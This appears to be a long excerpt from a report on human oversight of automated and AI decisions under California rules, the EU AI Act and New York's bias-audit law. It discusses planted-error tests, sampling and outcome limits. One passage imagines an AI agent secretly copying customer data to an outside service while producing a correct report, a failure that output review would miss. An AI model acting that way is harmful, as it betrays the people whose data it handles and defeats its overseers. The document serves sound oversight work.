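The first condition is close to technical fluency, because a reviewer who can read the software's output may still be unable to interpret it. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 drivers commit fraud, and that software flags 90 of them along with 2 percent of the 9,900 honest drivers. The flagged group then contains 90 guilty and 198 innocent drivers, so only about 31 percent of it has committed fraud. A reviewer who knows that the software "detects 90 percent of fraud" may wrongly conclude that a flagged driver is 90 percent likely to be guilty.

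Uber's risk staff would probably have met the third condition, since their protocols allowed them to rule out fraud. The protocols also required the steps in the second condition, but Uber gave the court little evidence that staff took those steps for the first three drivers. The first condition would have been hardest to prove, because Uber never established what the staff knew. The fourth driver's case might also be decided differently in California, because an interview supplies other relevant information but does not show that the interviewer could interpret a fraud flag.

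The consequences are milder than under the GDPR, however. California does not require a competent reviewer for these decisions, so a business whose reviewer fails the test may generally keep using the system. But it must then assess the risks, notify people before using the system on them, and give them access to information and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out. According to the National Law Review, it must also describe what the reviewer does, for example by disclosing that the reviewer lacks the authority to overrule the output.

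Before settling the wording, the California Privacy Protection Agency heard complaints from both sides, which it answered in *FSOR Appendix B*. Some commenters warned that the people overseeing automated systems may lack the specialised knowledge to audit them, and asked for an explicit requirement of sufficient time and resources. The agency refused, saying that the duty to analyse an output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. On that reading, Cigna's doctors, who spent 1.2 seconds on each denial, would have failed the second condition. Some businesses objected that nobody could review everything relevant. They wanted the rule to require only that a reviewer have the knowledge to analyse outputs when appropriate, without having to check each one. The agency answered that a reviewer does not have to analyse *all* information, but it kept the duty to review.

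The agency calls its definition a "clear performance-based standard", but a performance standard would normally specify a result, such as the share of wrong fraud flags that reviewers must catch. California's three conditions concern what reviewers know, do and may decide. A reviewer could meet all three and still miss most errors. Many of the programmers who tested an AI agent's code similarly failed to find its silent defects.

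### Three duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than either privacy law by making competent oversight a duty in itself, at least for high-risk AI systems. Many of these are stand-alone systems for sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing borrowers. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Article 4 binds both providers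 and deployers and covers AI literacy, which is the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. It applies to staff who use any AI system, including an ordinary chatbot.

In the hiring example used earlier, the provider would build the warning about poor audio and a way to switch off the scoring module. The employer would choose a manager who understands how a garbled transcript affects a score and is allowed to ignore the score, since the provider's tools and such a manager each do little good without the other.

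### What the EU changed in July 2026

An amending regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026. It weakened Article 4 and postponed the other two duties:

| Duty | Who must meet it | Before the amendment | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | Ensure, as far as possible, a sufficient level | Take measures to support its development |
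| Design for oversight (Article 14) | Providers | From 2 August 2026, or 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Competent overseers (Article 26(2)) | Deployers | The same dates as Article 14 | The same dates as Article 14 |

The new Article 4 adds that companies do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advises that companies should document their training and awareness programmes but need not certify that each employee is competent. EU legislators justified the change by arguing that a strict duty did not suit every company and particularly burdened small ones. That argument is reasonable for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements but less convincing for a bank's compliance department. However, Article 26(2) will eventually demand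 more of the people who oversee high-risk systems at the bank.

An employer that screens applicants with AI must already support its staff's AI literacy, but the AI Act does not oblige it to appoint a competent overseer until December 2027. The GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions apply in the meantime.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk duties will cover a stand-alone system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2027, leave it essentially unchanged, and never have to comply with Article 26(2) for it.

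The amendment does not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26(2), but it lets the European Commission limit some duties for AI in regulated products where product law gives at least equal protection. The Commission may limit the design duty in Article 14 but not the duty in Article 26(2) to assign competent overseers, so a hospital would keep that duty even if medical device law replaced part of what the AI Act requires of the manufacturer.

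The amendment to the AI Act may make an overseer's work easier by letting deployers use data on ethnicity, which the GDPR protects strictly, to detect and correct bias. An employer needs this data to check whether its hiring tool wrongly rejects more applicants from one ethnic group. Previously, the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use it for this purpose. Deployers must follow the same safeguards and may use the data only where strictly necessary. The amendment states that it does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

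### Who decides what "competent" means?

Article 26(2) does not specify how to measure the necessary competence. It requires no exam, no minimum share of errors caught, and no record showing that oversight works. US bank regulators expect "objective experts" to challenge models, but they do not set a test of competence either. A company could send its compliance officer on a one-day course, write a job description that includes the power to stop the system, and sincerely believe that it had complied.

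Lawmakers have good reasons to leave the standard open. A radiologist and a recruiter need different knowledge, and a single exam for both would have to be so general that passing it would prove little. Companies would also train people to pass whatever test the law named. A small firm may be unable to afford a formal assessment of the one person it has available. Courts can also demand evidence afterwards, as the Amsterdam court did, and consider the particular system and decision.

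By the time a court rules, people have already lost their work, and most of them will not sue. While the Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine argued that legislators were assuming human oversight could work. It cited the 2018 death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car in the United States. The car had driven itself for almost 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to become complacent and stop supervising it, and it alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision. The article blamed a design that let operators become distracted for long periods. It also described an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how it worked and several rounds of practice.

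The article proposed that providers run randomised controlled trials as part of the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. For a hiring tool, researchers could randomly assign recruiters to work with or without it, and deliberately give some of those using it poor recommendations. The trial would show whether recruiters reject the poor advice and still follow the good advice. If recruiters could not prevent the tool's bias, the provider would have to change the tool before anyone used it. The final Act does not require such trials.

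Such a trial would probably expose a badly designed system, but it would reveal less about a particular customer. Recruiters who catch errors in a quiet test with 20 applications may miss them at work with 800. The provider also carries out the conformity assessment for most stand-alone high-risk systems, so it would be judging a trial of its own product. An employer with three recruiters could not run a meaningful trial to check the result.

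The law could avoid most of these problems by requiring deployers to show how often their overseers catch errors on the job, while letting each deployer choose a way to measure this that suits its size and the harm at stake. This would cost a small firm more than a training certificate, but poor results would give a compliance officer an argument for more time.

Technical standards may eventually make Article 14 more precise. European standards bodies are preparing them, and authorities will presume that a system that follows an approved standard meets the requirements that standard covers. One draft, prEN 18229-1, deals with logging, transparency and human oversight. The standards' lateness was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. However, the presumption applies to the system, so a finished standard could specify what controls and information a provider needs to give an overseer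 without helping an employer judge whether its own manager is competent. The amendment requires the Commission to request further standards that serve both the AI Act and existing product laws, but it does not require a test of overseers.

### Why AI agents strain these duties

All these rules work best when a system produces a recommendation and a person then accepts or rejects it. An AI agent can take many steps before anyone reviews its work. Suppose a ride-hailing company replaces its fraud software with an agent that reads a driver's trip records, blocks the account, writes to the driver, assesses the reply and recommends closing the account. A member of the risk team then approves the closure.

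By then the block has cost the driver income, and the Dutch regulator treats such blocks as decisions that require their own safeguards. The employee may be able to unblock the account, as Article 14 of the AI Act envisages, but cannot restore the lost days of work. To satisfy the GDPR, the company might have to have a person review each block before it takes effect, which would remove much of the speed that made the agent attractive.

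California's second condition, that the reviewer consider other relevant information, also becomes harder to meet, because the agent has chosen which trips to show and summarised the driver's reply. If the agent left out the driver's explanation that a passenger had asked for a detour, the reviewer may not notice, just as Purolea's quality unit did not notice the missing process validation. A cautious company would let the reviewer open the original records and speak to the driver. This takes longer but doesn't require knowing how the agent works.

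A general-purpose agent also makes it harder to know which rules apply. One commenter told the California agency that its definition could cover agents that automate routine business functions. The agency replied that the duties depend on whether a business uses the tool to make a significant decision. The same agent could therefore be exempt when it orders office supplies but covered when it chooses between tenants. The AI Act's high-risk category also depends largely on a system's purpose. A compliance officer who keeps a list of approved tools would have to record how employees use each one and update the list when employees find a new use.

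Under Article 25, a company that starts using a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, can legally become its provider. It then has to meet Article 14's design duty for a system it did not build. The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A compliance officer can check the supplier's terms for such a clause before anyone uses the agent on job applications.

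## Checks that need no knowledge of how the model works

None of these laws requires a company to count the errors its overseers miss, but airports have counted their screeners' misses for at least two decades. They insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners inspect and record whether the screeners spot them. A supervisor can use the resulting scores without knowing how the X-ray machine works, and a compliance officer could test the reviewers of an AI system in much the same way.

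### How airports test their screeners

Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button. If the item was fictional, the screener learns this at once and inspects the bag's image again without it. If it was not, staff examine the bag. The hit rate is the share of fictional items a screener detects, and EU rules prescribe extra training for anyone whose hit rate falls below a threshold.

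The best evidence on these scores comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed nearly 1.2 million fictional items shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many items it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck, such as getting easy images. When the average hit rate was below 90 percent, scores needed about 100 items per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7.

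Multiplying the number of test items by *k* raises reliability from *r* to *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so doubling the number of items raises a reliability of 0.7 to 1.4/1.7, or about 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for the person tested. Reaching that level took an average of 214 items in six months, and many screeners saw fewer.

They then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners found 79 percent of the items. Those with a hit rate one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent higher odds of finding the item, roughly the difference between finding 79 and 85 percent. But hit rates were higher for fictional items than for real ones, so a score of 90 percent does not mean that a screener would find 90 percent of real weapons.

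One reason may be that some fictional items look wrong. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic. Monichetti and Snyder were already planning to test the images' realism for the US aviation regulator in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (2000). Screeners may also recognise items they have seen before. The average hit rate rose over the four years, and the researchers could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned the images.

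The airport's system also had no usable record of false alarms. A screener who pressed the button for every bag would look perfect if judged only by hit rate.

### Why people miss rare targets

Airports also use fictional weapons to keep screeners alert, because people are more likely to miss a target that rarely appears. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. Mitroff and Biggs studied millions of searches in a smartphone game in *The ultra-rare-item effect* and found that players were very bad at spotting the rarest items. The coding experiment described earlier found hints of the same problem among people who review an AI's work.

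Seeing more targets can help people detect them. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners got better at spotting banned objects while viewing a set of images full of them, and stayed better when the objects became rare again.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 planted Ts to 250 ordinary displays helped them find more of the ordinary Ts, with no more false alarms. In a second experiment, they searched for both T and O. When every planted letter was a T, they became better at finding Ts but not Os. A bank that plants only wrong income figures may likewise train its reviewers to look only at income.

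Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also raised false alarms. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found a similar trade-off among 290 people who labelled images of blood cells, a fifth of them cancerous, on a crowdsourcing platform. A third of the images had known answers, and people received feedback on these. When the researchers raised the cancerous share of those images from 20 to 50 percent, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the rest but raised more false alarms. In breast screening, inserting test cases did not lead to more cancers being found than having two people read each scan.

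Planted cases are therefore better established as a way to measure reviewers than as a way to improve them.

### Planting errors in AI output

The EDPS recommends threat image projection as a model for people who oversee automated decisions. Suppose a hospital uses AI to draft replies to patients, and doctors approve each draft. An experienced physician could take 20 good drafts and put one error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning. The hospital would mix them into the doctors' normal queue and block them from being sent. After reviewing each one, the doctor would learn whether they had caught the error. A compliance officer could run the test and count the results.

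Reviewers have done poorly when researchers planted errors to test them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 percent of the planted errors overall, 55 percent of the largest and 29 percent of the smallest. They also wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings.

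Noticing an error did not always lead the experts to act. They revised their own ratings in 21 percent of the instances with a planted error, hardly more often than when the AI was right (17 percent). A company should therefore record whether reviewers corrected the output as well as whether they doubted it.

If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 39 to 78 percent. If the AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5 percent of them wrong, the reviewer would catch about 300 of the 500 errors and miss about 200. Given the uncertainty in the catch rate, the number missed could be from about 110 to 305.

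Twenty cases are enough to reject a claim that the reviewer catches nearly everything, but not to rank the staff. A colleague who caught 15 of 20 would have an interval of 53 to 89 percent, which overlaps heavily with the first reviewer's. The company could start with a score for the whole team. If five reviewers together caught 60 of 100, the team's interval would be narrower, at about 50 to 69 percent.

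At ten minutes a case, a 20-case test takes each reviewer only a little over three hours, although an expert also has to write the cases. The test can also show whether reviewers are checking the cases, which an override rate cannot. If Cigna had planted test denials that the patient's file plainly contradicted, doctors who never opened the files would have approved nearly all of them.

All these estimates assume that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If planted errors are easier to spot, more real errors remain than the company thinks. Reviewers may also warn each other about the test cases. The company has to count false alarms as well as hits. The most serious risk is that a planted error escapes into real work, so before the test begins, someone has to check that the system will block it.

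### Reading a random sample

Planted cases test how well reviewers catch errors. A company can estimate how many real errors get past them by having a qualified person recheck a random sample of finished cases against the original records.

If 5 percent of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one error, because the chance that all 59 are right is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. If only 1 percent are wrong, the sample has to be 299 for the same chance. Estimating the error rate takes more cases than finding an error. Fifteen errors in 300 cases would suggest a rate of 5 percent, with an interval of about 3 to 8 percent.

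The sample has to include cases that nobody has flagged as suspicious. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates using AI to find mistakes in US food benefits. Even when the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, only 21 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing flagged cases alone, while 27 reached it when they also did ordinary review. The additional errors were in cases the AI had not flagged.

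A single sample may also be too small to show what happens to a minority. In the earlier hiring example, the tool wrongly rejected 5 percent of suitable native English speakers and 20 percent of suitable non-native speakers, who made up a tenth of suitable applicants. A random sample of 59 suitable applicants would include about six non-native speakers, of whom the tool would have wrongly rejected one or two. If the company instead drew 59 from each group, it would expect about 3 wrongful rejections among the native speakers and 12 among the non-native speakers, a clear difference.

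Rechecking 299 cases at ten minutes each takes about 50 hours. Whether to check a sample or everything depends on how serious a missed error would be. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), fully checking a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Checking every draft then saves time if more than 4.5 percent of drafts (27/600) contain an error. If a missed error wasted 100 hours, the threshold would fall to 0.45 percent.

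The EDPS notes that sampling usually finds errors after they have done harm, and that people whose cases are not sampled get no benefit from it. It suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. That is sensible, but the company must then correct for this oversampling when it estimates the overall error rate, or the estimate will be too high.

### Who can recognise an error

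A compliance officer can draw the sample, hide the reviewers' names and do the arithmetic, but deciding which outputs are wrong takes subject knowledge. In the blood cell experiment, members of the public could label the images because three professors who specialise in blood diseases had supplied the correct answers. Purolea's staff could have rechecked 299 AI-written procedures without noticing that process validation was missing.

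Even a qualified person may be less accurate than the AI. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the hypothetical example of a tool that diagnoses 90 percent of patients correctly and doctors who diagnose 80 percent correctly. Suppose that each diagnosis is a yes or no, and that the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. In 1,000 cases, the doctor is right and the tool wrong 80 times, while the tool is right and the doctor wrong 180 times. The doctor is therefore right in only 31 percent of their 260 disagreements. If a company counted every disagreement as an AI error, it would estimate the tool's error rate at 26 percent instead of 10 percent.

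The person who rechecks a sample therefore needs an advantage over the ordinary reviewer, such as more time, more records or later facts like a biopsy result. A panel of experts can also help, but only if its members are usually right. Epping and colleagues show that if each person has a probability *p* of being right, a majority of three independent people is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). This gives 0.90 when *p* is 0.8, but 0.35 when *p* is 0.4, so in the second case the panel is worse than one person. This can realistically happen when targets are rare. When 10 percent of the blood cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51 percent of the cancerous ones, and majority votes missed more.

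### Outcome limits and the power to stop

Samples and planted cases take expert time, but a company often already has records of complaints, reversed decisions and differences between groups. It can use these to set outcome limits, which are thresholds chosen in advance that trigger a stop or an investigation when crossed.

Suppose a lender's AI decides 2,000 loan applications a month, and staff reverse an average of 40 refusals a month after customers complain. The monthly count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about the square root of 40, or 6.3. The limit is often set three standard deviations above the average. Here that is about 59, and the count would exceed it by chance in well under 1 percent of months.

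The lender also compares refusal rates for 1,500 applicants from one group and 500 from another. It refuses about 30 percent of applicants, and the gap between the groups is normally 2 percentage points. With groups of this size, the gap has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, so the same rule gives a limit of about 9 points.

| Month | Refusals reversed (limit 59) | Gap in refusal rates, in points (limit 9) |
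|---|---|---|
| January | 38 | 1 |
| February | 44 | 3 |
| March | 35 | 2 |
| April | 42 | 4 |
| May | 47 | 6 |
| June | 51 | 10 |

In June the gap crosses its limit, but reversals stay within theirs. This could happen if people in the smaller group rarely complain, just as few patients appeal an insurer's denial. The compliance officer can see that something has changed without knowing how the model works. The chart does not prove discrimination, because the applicants may have changed too, but it is reason enough to have people rather than the model decide refusals while somebody investigates.

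A slow decline can continue for a long time without crossing a limit. The lender could add a rule to investigate after eight months in a row above the usual average, since any given eight months would all be above average by chance only about once in 256 times.

There is little direct evidence on outcome limits for AI. Airport screening is the closest established example, although its limit applies to the screeners instead of the machine. Screeners who fall below the threshold often have to complete remedial training and pass a recertification before they resume work. Because the consequence is fixed in advance, a supervisor does not have to argue for it each time.

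When JPMorgan's traders exceeded a risk limit in 2012, senior executives raised the limit. A company could guard against this by requiring a board committee to approve any change to a limit. It could also give one named person, with a deputy, the power to stop an AI system the same day without asking the business unit that profits from it. The compliance officer is a natural choice, unless that officer also runs operations, as at many investment advisers. The business unit should not be able to restart the system until someone independent has explained what went wrong.

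The power to stop a system is of little use if the company can't work without it. The lender needs enough staff to decide loans by hand for a few weeks, and keeping them may be the largest cost of an outcome limit. In a hospital, switching off a sepsis alert could harm patients, so it might be safer to keep the alert on and have nurses check more patients.

### Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer

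A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. To prevent this, a company can have reviewers record their own decision before seeing the AI's answer, then let them revise their decision. The EDPS reports that some radiology departments encourage this order and that it can reduce automation bias. The claim is plausible, but the EDPS supports it with only one citation, so the case is weaker than for planted errors.

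The method also records which decisions the reviewer changed after seeing the AI's answer. Suppose a reviewer changes 30 of 200 decisions, and an expert later finds that 18 changes corrected a mistake and 12 introduced one. The AI helped overall, but the reviewer was also too ready to follow it. Without a record of the first decisions, nobody could tell those 12 errors from mistakes the reviewer made independently.

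This method requires the reviewer to do the whole job, so the AI saves no time on these cases. A company could use it for a random tenth of cases and for the most serious ones. The method fails if reviewers enter a careless first answer because they know they can change it. It also offers no protection when an AI agent has already selected or summarised the evidence.

Warning reviewers about errors takes less work. In a hiring experiment by Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (*Check the box!*, 2023), people who were told that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those who were reminded of their responsibility did not.

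### Overseeing the overseers

Someone also has to make sure that the company runs these checks honestly. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes two degrees of oversight. First-degree overseers, such as a doctor who uses a diagnostic tool, can change a decision before it is made. Second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies, can only correct it afterwards. Laux argues that both may lack competence or have bad incentives, and that institutions should plan for this in the way democracies plan for bad rulers. The article makes six proposals, which a company could adapt as follows:

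| Proposal | What a company could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Test whether reviewers catch errors before relying on them | People may disagree about what a fair decision is |
| Periodic mandates | Rotate the people who audit the reviewers | New auditors have less experience |
| Collective decisions | Have several people decide serious cases | Groups can amplify a shared mistake |
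| Limited powers | Separate those who review cases, test reviewers and set limits | The people who provide the check may know less than those they check |
| Accountability | Let affected people appeal | They need an explanation before they can object |
| Transparency | Publish how oversight works and how reviewers scored | Laypeople have to be able to understand it |

Laux wrote these six proposals mainly for public institutions and supports them with theoretical arguments, but does not test them as a package. Laux expects all six to improve incentives where they apply but is less sure about their effect on competence, which rotation may even reduce. The AI Act requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. Laux notes that using two people may help against bad motives, but that two are almost always too few to improve accuracy by combining judgments.

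If a company can run only one of the six checks, justification is probably the most useful, because it would reveal a reviewer who catches nothing. Separating the roles matters because a department that tests itself has a reason to choose easy errors. It is also easier than it may seem, since internal audit can plant the test cases and keep the answers.

### Failures nobody thought to measure

One could reasonably object that such checks catch only the failures someone thought to look for. The search for Ts and Os supports this objection, as does *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), which concerns a working system of AI agents. An automatic checker looked for known kinds of failure in the system every day but, in an offline test, caught none of four kinds that the developers had held back. In an earlier study of 22 incidents in the system, people who looked at what users saw had discovered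 about 70 percent, while tests had caught almost none of the failures that produced plausible but wrong output.

The objection is strong against planted cases and outcome limits, but weaker against random sampling, because a person who rechecks a whole case can notice a problem nobody anticipated. A company should therefore have experts read part of each sample without a checklist, and turn each new kind of error they find into a planted case. Complaints can also reveal unexpected problems if someone reads them as well as counting them.

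*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reading outputs misses some of the errors AI systems make, and that nobody can list every way an agent might fail. For example, an agent might produce a correct report after copying customer data to an outside service. The report would pass any recheck, and only a record of the agent's actions would reveal the leak. Checking a sample of outputs can also miss very rare failures. If one decision in 10,000 is disastrous, a random sample would need about 30,000 decisions for a 95 percent chance of including a disastrous one.

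A specialist has to judge whether an agent's log is complete, whether an outsider could manipulate the system, and whether a vendor tested the model on its training data. A specialist also has to find the cause of an error and judge the repair. If a vendor says it has fixed the lender's model, the compliance officer can plant new cases and watch the next few months of the chart, but the vendor may have corrected only the kind of case that crossed the limit. Only someone who can examine the model can find out whether the same fault affects other applicants.

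## Outside auditors and AI assistants as borrowed expertise

A company with no technical specialist on staff can hire one from outside. Since July 2023, New York City has made some employers do this by enforcing the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. A newer option is to use one AI system to help staff evaluate another.

### New York's bias audit

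New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants for a job in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results, and must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

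The audit consists mainly of calculating impact ratios. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool advances, and divides it by the rate of the group with the highest rate. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool advances 100 men and 60 women. The selection rates are 50 and 30 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women.

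US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. To reach 0.8 in this example, the tool would have to advance 80 women. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and, according to the city's guidance, does not require an employer to act on a bad result. Other discrimination laws still apply, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 may give a future plaintiff evidence.

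A compliance officer can check this arithmetic with a calculator, but interpreting the result takes some knowledge of statistics. One of the city's worked examples is a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". For a scoring tool, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The women's ratio is 0.82, just above the usual threshold, but the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The example includes only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median, and a fourth would have raised their ratio to 0.44. A technically fluent officer would ask for data on more applicants before dismissing the 0.33 or treating it as proof of bias.

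### What the ratio leaves out

A tool that chose applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1, because the ratio does not measure whether a tool picks the right people. The hiring tool described earlier advanced 95 percent of suitable native English speakers and 80 percent of suitable non-native speakers, a ratio of 0.84. That satisfies the four-fifths rule, although the tool rejected suitable non-native speakers four times as often as suitable native speakers. A New York audit would not have to report that ratio, because the law covers race, ethnicity and sex but not first language, age or disability.

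For scoring tools, the median may be the wrong place to compare groups. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and note that employers choose their own cut-off scores. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and that the employer interviews only the top tenth:

| | Applicants | Scored above the median | Interviewed |
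|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 500 | 150 |
| Women | 1,000 | 500 | 50 |
| Women's impact ratio | | 1.0 | 0.33 |

The audit would report perfect equality while men received three-quarters of the interviews.

Many applicants also decline to state their race or sex, and 83 percent of the audits lacked this information for some of the people the tool had assessed. Suppose a tool advances 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.9, but another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the true ratio would be 0.6. If all were women whom it advanced, the ratio would be about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of calculation for the published audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that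 these applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28 percent.

The numbers may not even describe the employer that publishes them. The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer that has never used the tool may rely entirely on data from others. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data. In some audits the test data were applicant scores from a random number generator, which would give every group similar results however biased the tool was. One vendor nevertheless announced that an audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". A compliance officer without technical fluency could easily file that statement as evidence.

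### The employer decides whether the law applies

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. So two employers using the same software can have different duties. Each has to judge how much its managers depend on the score, and the ICO's evidence from Britain suggests employers often get this wrong.

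For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit. The students spent at most 30 minutes on each employer and may have missed some reports, though applicants would have the same difficulty finding them.

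These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider cannot check this without knowing how each employer uses its software. Wright and colleagues call the situation "null compliance".

Employers also have a financial reason to stay outside the law's scope. The researchers estimate that the maximum fine for ignoring the law for a full year is $547,500, while a discrimination case could cost far more. This may partly explain why the published results looked so good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger, later collection, 53 percent of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, so the two figures conflict less than they seem.

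### Who pays the auditor

The employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The rules exclude anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. But the city does not license auditors or keep an approved list.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts and practitioners. Many had audited companies with which they already had a relationship. Several also sold advice on using AI responsibly, and two said this kind of work paid better than the audit. US law bars a company's financial auditors from selling it certain other services, but the interviewees disagreed about whether an AI auditor should give advice. One argued that working closely with clients improved their data and therefore the audit. That may be true, but an auditor who hopes to sell a client more work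 has a reason to avoid upsetting it.

We cannot tell from published results whether auditors are too lenient. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that one auditor marked tools as "passed", but they found no published audit in which it had failed one. The auditor may have been lenient, or clients whose tools failed may not have published the reports.

Even an honest auditor needs the vendor's cooperation, and the law puts no duty on the vendor. One interviewee called vendors one of the biggest obstacles to compliance, and others described non-disclosure agreements that kept them from the data. Some clients collected no data on ethnicity or gender and concluded that their tools could not be biased. Another assumed, without data, that half its applicants were women.

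The same interviewee told Groves and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith could very easily select data that "would give stellar results". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same tool, and the employer would need to know enough to ask why.

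### How the city checked the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

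The city's technology office could have helped, but the department did not consult it. But a lack of technical knowledge is only part of the explanation. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the auditors' independence and the public posting of results, as well as data and methods. A careful reader could check the posting without technical skill.

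The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75 percent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer suspected of the violation. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to consult the technology office. It refused to set up a process for finding violators that no one had complained about. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, but they write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would benefit from it.

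The department has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Sam Levine, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Levine became commissioner early in 2026 and previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits and fewer careless ones, but it will not change what the impact ratio measures or who chooses the auditor.

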